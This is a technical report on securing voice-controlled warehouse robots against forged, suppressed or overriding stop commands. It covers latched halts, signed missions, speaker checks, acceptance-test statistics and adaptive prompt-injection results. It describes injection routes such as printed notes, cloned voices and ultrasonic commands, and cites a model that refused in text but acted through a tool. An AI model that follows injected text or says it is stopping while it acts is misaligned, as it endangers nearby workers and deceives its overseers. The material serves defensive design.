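Other defences target commands hidden in ultrasound. Surve and colleagues describe a device that transmits ultrasonic guard tones. The microphone's distortion then shifts a hidden command into the audible range, where a filter can identify and subtract it. They suggest mounting the transmitters on a humanoid's head and cleaning the signal before speech recognition. *SUAD* (2025) also uses microphone distortion to block inaudible commands, and reports that this does not affect the voice assistant's normal operation. Neither approach helps against an ordinary loudspeaker that plays a stop word or audible noise.

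### A halt the planner cannot cancel

Once a stop command has arrived, the motion controller has to remember it. Let *h* be true while the robot is halted, *s*₁ to *s*ₙ be the stop inputs, and *r* be a valid restart from an authorised person. At each step, the controller calculates the new state

*h*′ = *s*₁ ∨ *s*₂ ∨ … ∨ *s*ₙ ∨ (*h* ∧ ¬*r*),

where ∨ means "or", ∧ means "and" and ¬ means "not". Any stop input halts the robot, and it stays halted until a valid restart arrives while no stop input is active. The planner can supply one of the stop inputs but has no access to *r*. A written note may convince the planner that the aisle is clear, but the controller will still discard its command to drive.

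The controller has to enforce this rule because a model's words and actions can differ. *From Acoustic Sensing to Physical Actions* (Wang, Kang and colleagues, 2026), a survey of security in audio-based agents, cites cases in which a model refused a harmful request in its text but carried it out through a tool command. A planner could likewise reply that it is stopping and still send a movement command.

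*PSG-Agent* (2025) uses a similar one-way rule for software agents. A monitor reviews each plan and may tighten the restrictions on it but never weaken them. That rule exists only in the monitor's prompt, so it is less dependable than VoiceGuard's check for an active interruption, which is ordinary code.

The rule is too strict for stops that the planner itself initiates. If the warehouse robot stops to let a pallet truck pass, it should not need a supervisor to continue. The controller can record where each stop came from and let the planner clear only its own. Written text could still cause the planner to clear one of its stops too early, as the signs in *CHAI* led GPT-4o to proceed towards an obstacle. In that case, a laser scanner connected to the safety controller has to protect people.

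A stop is harder to classify when only the planner recognised the person's request. If a worker says "keep away from me", the controller registers a planner stop and would let the planner clear it. A cautious fix is to require an authorised restart whenever the microphone picked up speech shortly before the planner stopped. In a noisy aisle, that could apply to many ordinary stops. The designer must then choose between more interruptions and leaving these indirect requests open to an override.

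### A pause for any voice and an emergency stop for the button

A voice command should trigger only a quick pause, and the button should trigger an emergency stop that is latched, meaning it holds until someone resets it. A false voice command then delays the robot only briefly, and someone who needs the power off can still press the button.

A pause that causes little disruption also allows a more sensitive detector. Oh and colleagues' puzzle-assembling arm requires the same high confidence for "start" as for "stop", although wrongly starting is far more dangerous than wrongly stopping. A designer should lower the threshold for "stop" and keep the one for "start" high. If this caused two extra false pauses an hour, each lasting 30 seconds, the robot would lose less than 2 per cent of its working time.

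A paused robot's motors still have power, so a software fault or an attacker could move it. The safety controller therefore has to monitor the wheels and joints and cut the power if they move. A pause should also become a latched stop when a second person calls for help or a sensor confirms serious danger.

The designer also has to decide what the arm does during the pause. Leaving this to the model that controls the movements can go wrong. *Teaching Vision-Language-Action Models to Stop Safely* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes simulations in which an ordinary model started a task and then handed control to versions trained not to carry it out. Several versions did not turn on a stove when they had control from the beginning, but turned it on in every trial when they took over midway. In another task, some versions left the job unfinished but dropped the bottle they were holding.

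Liu and colleagues then trained a model to keep the arm still and the gripper in its current state. This version finished the forbidden tasks in 1.3 per cent of trials, compared with 99.7 per cent for the original, and dropped nothing. The study did not test spoken stop commands or use a physical robot.

The researchers used the method only on tasks where a fixed program that kept the arm motionless had already passed their checks. The motion controller can run such a program itself when it receives a stop command, so no altered image can make it continue. On the warehouse robot, the program would keep the gripper closed around the parcel unless someone opened it by hand.

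### Checking an alarm after the robot has paused

A sensor may be able to verify a spoken alarm such as "the motor is on fire", but the robot should pause its motion before checking. If it kept moving at one metre per second during a two-second check, it would travel two metres towards a hazard that might be real.

The evidence has to come from a source the speaker cannot control. On the warehouse robot, a thermometer could check a warning about an overheating motor, a smoke detector could check for a fire, and a laser scanner could look for a person in the aisle. Three alarms from one microphone should count as one source.

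A reading that confirms the alarm should trigger a latched emergency stop and a call for help. A normal reading is weaker evidence that the alarm is false, because the motor may be cool while the burning smell comes from the battery, or the robot may have no sensor that can detect a shelf about to fall. The robot should therefore remain paused and send the reading, with a recording of the alarm, to someone authorised to restart it, who can check the aisle and quickly decide whether to do so.

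Recordings also help expose an attack. People never say a phrase exactly the same way twice, so several identical recordings point to a loudspeaker. Staff can then search for the device, but the robot should keep pausing because a worker might shout while the loudspeaker is playing.

This arrangement cannot check a plain "stop", because the command makes no claim about a hazard. The person may have seen something that no sensor can measure, so their wish is reason enough to pause. An attacker who knows this will send "stop" instead of a false report of fire, and the robot will lose time until someone finds the source of the command.

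### Whose voice may restart the robot

Speaker verification compares a voice with recordings of authorised people. It has to happen before the software reduces speech to text, which is why the prompt about registered voices did little in Steinberg and Gal's study.

Applied to stop commands, speaker verification would make the robot ignore visitors, new staff and anyone whose frightened shout differed too much from a calm recording. Wang and colleagues describe two related techniques with the same problem. One trains a model not to respond to bystanders, and the other filters out speech not addressed to the device. Both can protect privacy in a home, but a robot has to respond when a bystander in its path tells it to stop.

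Verification is more useful for restarts and new tasks, where rejecting a genuine request only causes a delay, but it is still not strong enough on its own. Suppose a system accepts 98 per cent of requests from authorised people and 1 per cent from impostors, and nine requests in ten are genuine. An accepted request then has a 99.89 per cent chance of being genuine, which is below the 99.98 per cent that the earlier cost example requires for a restart. If cloned voices pass half the time, the figure drops to about 95 per cent. Verifying the voice also does not establish whether the aisle is clear.

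*Piggybacking on Perception* (2026), a study of hidden audio instructions, also objects that collecting voice samples from everyone is impractical for the many devices that serve changing groups of people, and that attackers have repeatedly fooled speaker recognition with imitated voices. *Safety in Embodied AI* lists a countermeasure called AntiFake, which adds small disturbances to recordings to make cloning harder. It can protect a speech that a supervisor posts online, but not their live voice if an attacker records it in the aisle.

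*Piggybacking on Perception* suggests that a system may ask the user for a second confirmation. For a restart, that confirmation should come through a badge or an authenticated handset, because a loudspeaker that can say "resume" can also say "yes". The robot has to stay halted while it waits. Wang and colleagues found that tools for controlling an agent's actions rarely account for who spoke or to whom, so a designer probably cannot buy this combination ready-made.

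### Signed missions and two gates

An attacker may also try to change the task. Chepuri and Srivastava (2026), in *AuthGuard-R*, give the example of a hospital robot carrying medicine to nurse station 101. A printed notice claims the station is closed and redirects deliveries to station 103. The new route may be safe, but nobody with authority chose it.

In their design, an operator first approves a structured mission. The mission specifies the robot, the permitted actions, objects and areas, numerical limits, the conditions for each action and an expiry time. The operator signs it cryptographically so that the software can detect any later change.

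The planner then proposes actions, and a program converts each one into a standard form that records where its information came from. An authorisation gate checks the signature, expiry time and robot identity, then compares the proposed action with the mission. A separate safety gate checks whether the action is physically safe. If *G*ₐ is true when the first gate accepts an action and *G*ₛ when the second does, the controller executes it only when

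*G*ₐ ∧ *G*ₛ

is true.

The design limits what each source of information can do. An authenticated operator can change the mission, and trusted sensors can update the robot's position. Text in the camera's view can describe the surroundings but cannot change the mission. The design treats nearby speech as untrusted, and the planner can only propose actions.

Chepuri and Srivastava first tested 11 handwritten actions that were physically safe but unauthorised. A safety gate alone let all 11 through. Combined with an authorisation gate, it blocked all 11 and accepted seven legitimate actions. The researchers then ran 120 attacks on each of two language models. Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5 proposed an unauthorised action in 23 trials, and Alibaba's Qwen2.5 7B did so in 86. The authorisation gate rejected all 109 actions.

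Those rejections show that the program worked on these attacks, but they are less impressive than a similar score for a language model would be, because once an action is in the standard form, the program only has to compare its destination or object with the signed list. The evidence that it lets ordinary work continue is weak, since seven acceptances are statistically consistent with a program that wrongly rejects about a third of legitimate actions.

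In one early failure, a mission allowed the robot to return to base but omitted the condition that its battery had to be low, so the gate accepted an action the researchers had meant to forbid. After they added the condition, the gate rejected the same action. The signature protects what the operator approved, including any omissions by the operator or the software.

The same weakness also affects stop commands. If a note tells the robot to carry on after a stop, the resulting actions may all belong to its signed mission, and the authorisation gate would accept them. The mission therefore needs a condition that no stop is active, and the motion controller has to supply that information. Without this condition, the design protects against a changed destination but still allows the simplest override, a note telling the robot to carry on.

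Chepuri and Srivastava describe attacks that use false emergencies, but their model trials had no category for attacks that keep a robot stopped. Their security proofs also exclude denial of service. The two researchers did not connect the gates to a robot, a simulator or ROS 2.

The gate blocks ordinary actions when it fails, so crashing it would stop the robot's work. To keep emergency responses available, the researchers propose a small set of actions approved in advance, such as stopping, releasing dangerous force, returning to a safe position and asking for help. They suggest narrow conditions for these actions. A stop should have no conditions and should bypass the authorisation gate, because a missing rule or a crash in the gate could suppress it. Returning to a safe position involves movement, so a stranger should not be able to trigger it by voice.

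### The complete design on the warehouse robot

Suppose a warehouse worker sees the robot approaching a colleague and shouts "stop". The detector on the separate board signals the safety controller, which brakes the base and holds the arm still. If recognition takes 0.7 seconds from the start of the word and the robot brakes at two metres per second squared, a robot moving at one metre per second travels about 95 centimetres before stopping. At half that speed it travels about 41 centimetres, so a lower speed limit near people reduces the harm from a slow or missed stop without any new security technology.

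An attacker now has fewer ways to set the robot moving again. A note stating that the aisle is clear may change the planner's proposal, but the controller discards the proposal because a stop is active. A clone of the supervisor's voice also fails, because a restart requires a badge at the start control. The person who uses the badge has to look at the aisle first, but using the badge doesn't prove that they did.

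The attacker can still halt the robot by playing "stop" through a loudspeaker, but staff can end each pause within a minute and use the recordings to look for the loudspeaker. If the attacker plays loud noise instead, the hearing test slows or pauses the robot. A robot that accepts stop commands from everyone will lose some work to these attacks.

The wired button is still needed because it removes power reliably, but someone has to reach the robot to press it. If the robot is eight metres ahead of a worker and moving away at one metre per second, a worker running at three metres per second needs four seconds to catch it, and the robot travels another four metres in that time. Someone in front of the robot would have to move towards it to press the button. The authenticated handset works from farther away, and people without one can shout.

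The table assumes that the owner installs all of these measures. A dash means that the measure has little direct effect.

| Measure | Suppression | Forgery | Override | What remains exposed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate stop detector wired to the safety controller | Works without the network or planner | – | Notes cannot affect recognition | Noise, crafted sound and words not on its list |
| Regular hearing test | Turns lasting noise into a slowdown or pause | – | – | Short bursts, a covered microphone and deliberate jamming to halt the robot |
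| Halted state that the planner cannot clear | – | – | Blocks notes and speech that tell the robot to continue | Stops that the planner made on its own initiative |
| Quick pause for any voice | Allows a more sensitive detector | Makes each false stop cheaper | – | Repeated false stops |
| Sensor check after pausing | – | Helps staff to identify a false alarm | – | Plain "stop" commands and hazards that no sensor measures |
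| Badge for restarting | – | – | Blocks recordings and cloned voices | A stolen badge or a careless check of the aisle |
| Signed mission that forbids movement during a stop | – | – | Blocks changed tasks and movement while halted | Missing rules and a compromised gate |
| Authenticated handset with a heartbeat | Turns jamming into a stop | Rejects imitated and replayed commands | Rejects imitated restarts | A stolen handset and deliberate jamming to halt the robot |
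| Wired button on the chassis | Works despite noise, notes and jamming | – | Requires a manual reset and a separate start | People out of reach, unnecessary presses and an altered safety controller |

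## Measuring whether the stop path holds

Nobody has tested the complete design, so the owner has to test the finished robot before people work beside it. The acceptance test has to measure how reliably the robot halts, how far it travels before halting, and how much work it loses to false stops, both in normal use and under attack.

### Figures to report together

Testers should report all five figures below, each with and without an attack, because a useless robot can score perfectly on any one of them. For example, a robot that never moves misses no stops, and a robot with its microphone unplugged never halts for a forged shout.

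| Figure | How to measure it | What a good value can hide |
|---|---|---|
| Missed stops | Share of genuine stop commands after which the robot does not halt within the stated distance | A robot that halts at every sound |
| False stops | Halts per working hour with no genuine command or hazard | A robot that ignores people |
| Disruption rate | Share of trials in which the robot interrupts its task in any way | A robot that ignores real warnings |
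| Genuine-hazard response | Share of real warnings on which the robot acts with its defences on | A robot that stalls whenever anyone speaks |
| Time and distance to standstill | From the start of the word or press until all movement ends | Stops that never happened, which have no time to record |

Fingerprint readers and other biometric systems can also fail in two opposite ways, by rejecting the right person or accepting the wrong one. ISO/IEC's *Information technology — Biometric performance testing and reporting* (2021) requires testers to report both error rates for systems that verify identity, and discourages single-number summaries.

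In Steinberg and Gal's four-turn conversations, the prompt that tells models to distrust audio cut Gemini's hard stops from 63.0 per cent of attacked turns to zero, but Gemini still interrupted its task on 30.7 per cent of them. InternVL's hard stops fell from 78.2 to 16.5 per cent, while its disruption rate fell only from 86.0 to 78.7 per cent. Reporting only hard stops would leave out this remaining disruption and how rarely the models acted on real warnings with that prompt.

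Net disruption can also mislead. When prompted to check warnings against the camera image, the version of Qwen without safety behaviour had a net disruption of −33.2 percentage points. It interrupted its task less often under attack than without one, because it was barely usable to begin with. Testers should report both interruption rates alongside the difference.

### What a run of clean stops proves

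If a robot misses a share *p* of stop commands, and the trials are independent, it halts in all of *n* trials with probability (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The 95 per cent upper bound is the value of *p* at which such a clean run would happen only one time in twenty:

*p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*).

| Clean stops in a row | Upper bound on the miss rate |
|---|---|
| 20 | 13.9% |
| 59 | just under 5% |
| 100 | 3.0% |
| 299 | just under 1% |
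| 2,995 | just under 0.1% |

If a stop command works in all *n* trials, the upper limit on its failure rate is roughly 3/*n* at 95 per cent confidence, which ISO/IEC calls the rule of 3. For 20 successes in 20 trials, the survey *Physical AI* (2026) gives a success rate of at least 83.2 per cent, or a failure rate of up to 16.8 per cent. This is higher than the 15 per cent given by the rule of 3 because the survey uses a two-sided interval, which splits the 5 per cent risk of error between a lower and an upper limit.

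A robot's true miss rate has to be well below the 1 per cent bound for it to have a good chance of passing. At 0.5 per cent, it would get through 299 trials without a miss only 22 per cent of the time. Even at 0.1 per cent, it would fail about one test in four. A plan that allows one miss needs 473 trials for the same bound.

Testers have to choose between these plans before they start. If they add trials after a miss until the total looks acceptable, the 95 per cent figure no longer holds. Sequential tests, whose stopping rules allow for repeated checks of the results, can save time. *Physical AI* cites one that needed up to 32 per cent fewer trials to compare robot control models.

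Small samples also mislead when an attack succeeds in every run. Dorzhiev's malicious text worked in five runs out of five, but in only 61 per cent of 100 runs (95 per cent interval 51 to 71). At a true rate of 61 per cent, five successes in a row would occur about one time in twelve. Reporting an interval for the five runs would have shown this uncertainty, because five out of five is compatible with any rate above about 55 per cent.

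Dorzhiev recommends at least 100 runs. *Learning Dexterous Manipulation* (2026) gives a similar number for robot trials, because with 100 trials the margin of error is at most about ten percentage points. That is enough to estimate how often an attack works, but not to show that missed stops are rare. To estimate a miss rate of about 1 per cent to within roughly a third of its value, testers need about 30 misses, or 3,000 trials. For a rate of 0.1 per cent, NIST (2015) calculates 30,000 trials.

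Testers also need a rule for counting trials in which the software gives no answer. Dorzhiev's 15 timeouts were counted as failed attacks, and leaving them out would raise the attack success rate from 61 to 72 per cent. In a stop test, a timeout that leaves the robot moving counts as a missed stop.

### Three hundred shouts from ten people

The bound holds only if the trials are independent, and trials that share a speaker, a room or a recording are not. Suppose a recogniser misses every shout from one person in twenty and detects every shout from everyone else. If ten people shout 30 times each, there is a 60 per cent chance that the recogniser can detect all ten of them. The robot would then pass the test by stopping in all 300 trials, but in use it would fail to stop for 5 per cent of the staff.

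Playing one recording 300 times is worse still, since a recogniser that identifies it correctly once will probably do so every time. Trials in one room share the same echoes and the robot's usual approach. Trials in one continuous run can also share a temporary condition, such as a speech service that happened to connect properly that morning. *HolidayFactory 1.0* (2026), a set of test tasks for industrial robots, recommends treating a whole run as the unit when each job depends on the state left by earlier ones.

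Liu and Peng (2019), in *Statistical Testing on ASR Performance via Blockwise Bootstrap*, measured how much correlation between errors matters when comparing two speech recognisers. They simulated 3,000 utterances in groups of 30, with a correlation of only 0.1 between errors in the same group. Intervals meant to contain the true difference 95 per cent of the time did so 69 per cent of the time.

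Their remedy is to draw whole groups at random, such as all of one speaker's recordings, recalculate the result many times, and take the interval from the spread of the results. On real meeting recordings, this made the interval about twice as wide. The method doesn't help when a test has no misses, because every redrawn sample also has none. The cautious choice is then to use the number of speakers as *n*. Ten speakers give an upper bound of 26 per cent on the share of people the robot has trouble hearing, and 59 speakers lower it to just under 5 per cent.

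Repeated shouts from one person are still useful, because a single shout would probably not reveal that a recogniser misses one in five of that person's commands. A reasonable compromise is to have many speakers each shout a few times from different positions, and to restart the robot between speakers.

The people speaking in the test should resemble those who will be in the aisle, including visitors and new staff. ISO/IEC requires biometric testers to report their participants' ages and genders, how they recruited and trained them, and how closely the group matches the intended users. The same information would help an owner judge a stop test. Testers should raise the noise in steps to find where misses begin, for example from 10 decibels quieter than the shout to 10 decibels louder, measured at the microphone. A miss rate averaged over all noise levels depends mostly on which levels the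 testers included.

### Why trials cannot establish a safety rating

Performance level c, the minimum for an emergency stop, allows fewer than three dangerous failures per million hours. If a system runs for *T* hours without a dangerous failure, the 95 per cent upper bound on its failure rate is about 3/*T* per hour. Showing that one robot meets this limit therefore takes about a million hours, or 114 years, without a dangerous failure. A hundred robots running day and night would need almost 14 months.

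Voice trials fall far short of this. If someone shouts "stop" once in every eight-hour shift and the robot misses 1 per cent of shouts, it misses 1,250 per million hours, more than 400 times the limit. Testers would need about 125,000 independent trials without a miss to show that the rate was below three per million hours. The comparison is rough, because the rating covers control system failures rather than misheard words, but the gap is too large for this to change the conclusion.

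Engineers calculate these ratings from the known failure rates of switches and relays, combined with the effect of duplicate circuits and automatic fault checks. There is no comparable data for predicting how often a speech recogniser will fail on a new speaker's voice. Pressing the chassis button 60 times can reveal a wiring mistake or worn brakes, but it does not establish the button's rating.

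### From a shout to standstill

The distance a robot travels after someone starts to say "stop" is

*d* = *v*(*t*₁ + *t*₂) + *v*² / (2*a*),

where *v* is its speed, *t*₁ the length of the word, *t*₂ the delay before braking and *a* the deceleration. The table uses a word lasting 0.4 seconds, VoiceGuard's median delay of 210 milliseconds and braking at two metres per second squared.

| Speed | During the word | During the delay | While braking | Total |
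|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 m/s | 0.20 m | 0.11 m | 0.06 m | 0.37 m |
| 1.0 m/s | 0.40 m | 0.21 m | 0.25 m | 0.86 m |
| 1.5 m/s | 0.60 m | 0.32 m | 0.56 m | 1.48 m |

A robot moving at 1.5 metres per second covers 32 centimetres in 210 milliseconds. That is less than a quarter of the total distance, so a specification that quoted only that delay would understate it. Xiao and Cossovich's figure leaves out the time taken to say the word, which is the largest part of the total. It does include the arm's braking, so a wheeled base would need its own measurement.

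The robot takes 1.36 seconds to stop from that speed. Someone walking towards it at 1.5 metres per second covers another two metres in that time, so they would have to shout when it was about 3.5 metres away. A slippery floor or a heavy load that halved the deceleration would add 56 centimetres to the robot's stopping distance. Testers should measure at the highest permitted speed, with the heaviest load and on the worst floor in the building.

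A median is the wrong figure for a pass condition because half of all stops take longer. If testers count any halt beyond the stated distance as a missed stop, and 299 independent trials produce no misses, they can be 95 per cent confident that at least 99 per cent of stops under the same conditions will be within that distance.

### An attacker chooses the worst case

The same formula is much less useful for attacks. It assumes that the trials are a random sample of what the robot will face, whereas an attacker looks for an input that works and uses it repeatedly.

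Dorzhiev's text filter blocked all the known attacks in the test but let through 10.2 per cent of the disguised ones. These all came from two of the 19 disguised texts, which worked in 30 and 28 of their 30 trials, so an attacker who found either text would succeed almost every time.

Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025), in *The Attacker Moves Second*, attacked 12 defences for language models with methods adapted to each one. Reported attack success rates had been near zero for most of the defences, but the adapted attacks succeeded more than 90 per cent of the time against most of them. *Defending against Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks via Reasoning-enabled Task Alignment* (2026) found a smaller gap. Defences that did well against fixed attacks let through up to 50 per cent of adapted ones, on test cases chosen for their vulnerability.

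These experiments involved text and software agents, not robots. They are still relevant to any planner that relies on a prompt for its defence, because an attacker can reword a note or a warning just as easily.

*Strengthening AI Agent Hijacking Evaluations*, from CAISI, the US government's centre for AI standards, describes a procedure that robot testers could copy. The team developed new attacks on one set of tasks and measured them on tasks it had held back. The best new attack succeeded against Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a 2024 model, 81 per cent of the time, compared with 11 per cent for the best existing attack. In a separate test on five malicious tasks, allowing 25 attempts instead of one raised the average success rate from 57 to 80 per cent, and an attacker using a loudspeaker in an aisle can make 25 attempts in a few minutes.

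For the warehouse robot, the owner would give a team the design documents, the prompts, a copy of the recogniser and a fixed amount of time to find the strongest suppression, forgery and override attacks. The testers would then measure those attacks with new speakers and positions. Results from the trials used to develop an attack would overstate its strength, because the best of many attempts is partly lucky. If the robot resists the attacks, the report should state how much the team knew and how long it had, since a team with more knowledge or time might still succeed.

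Conventional code is easier to check than a language model. *Evaluation of Prompt Injection Defenses in Large Language Models* (2026) describes an automated attacker that adapted over hundreds of rounds to extract secrets from language models. Every defence that relied on the model to protect itself eventually failed, while a filter in the surrounding program leaked nothing in 15,000 attacks.

A program can test the controller's rule for staying halted exhaustively, because the six stop inputs, the current state and the restart signal have only 2⁸ = 256 combinations. This verifies only the rule, so trials on the robot are still necessary to find faulty wiring or another route to the motors.

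### A test plan for the warehouse robot

All counts and pass conditions below are illustrative. A risk assessment would have to set the real ones.

| Test | Trials | Pass condition |
|---|---|---|
| Chassis button at full speed and load | 60 | Every halt within the stated distance, and no movement when someone releases the button |
| Loss of the handset's signal | 60 | Braking within 0.3 seconds, and no movement when the signal returns |
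| Spoken "stop" in working noise | 60 speakers, 5 shouts each | No missed or late stops |
| Spoken "stop" under the strongest sound attack | The same 60 speakers, 5 shouts each | The robot halts in time or has already paused because it cannot hear |
| Strongest notes, speech and radio messages telling a halted robot to continue | 100 of each | No movement, and a record of every attempt |
| Ordinary conversation, then the strongest false alarms | 100 of each | At most 2 interruptions during conversation, and work resumes within a minute of each false stop |
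| Real people warning of staged hazards | 100 | At least 95 pauses |
| Normal work with no attack | 40 hours | At most two false stops an hour |

The 1,320 trials would take 66 hours at three minutes each, in addition to the 40 hours of normal work. The two voice tests should be mixed in random order so that tired speakers do not affect one more than the other. Whoever scores the halts should not know which condition was running. *Learning Dexterous Manipulation* reports that one robotics team took this precaution in its trials.

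If the robot misses none of the five shouts from each of 60 speakers, the owner can be 95 per cent confident that it would miss one or more of the five from fewer than 5 per cent of people. Lowering that figure to below 1 per cent takes 299 speakers, again without a miss. A robot that relies on its planner to understand warnings is most likely to fail the hazard test, because the planners in Steinberg and Gal's study rarely halted in response to descriptions of danger.

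After a failure, the owner should fix the cause before repeating the test with new speakers, because retesting without a fix makes a lucky pass more likely. A robot that fails for 5 per cent of people has a 4.6 per cent chance of passing the 60-speaker test by luck, but a 38 per cent chance of passing at least once in ten attempts. The acceptance report therefore has to list every attempt, including the failed ones.
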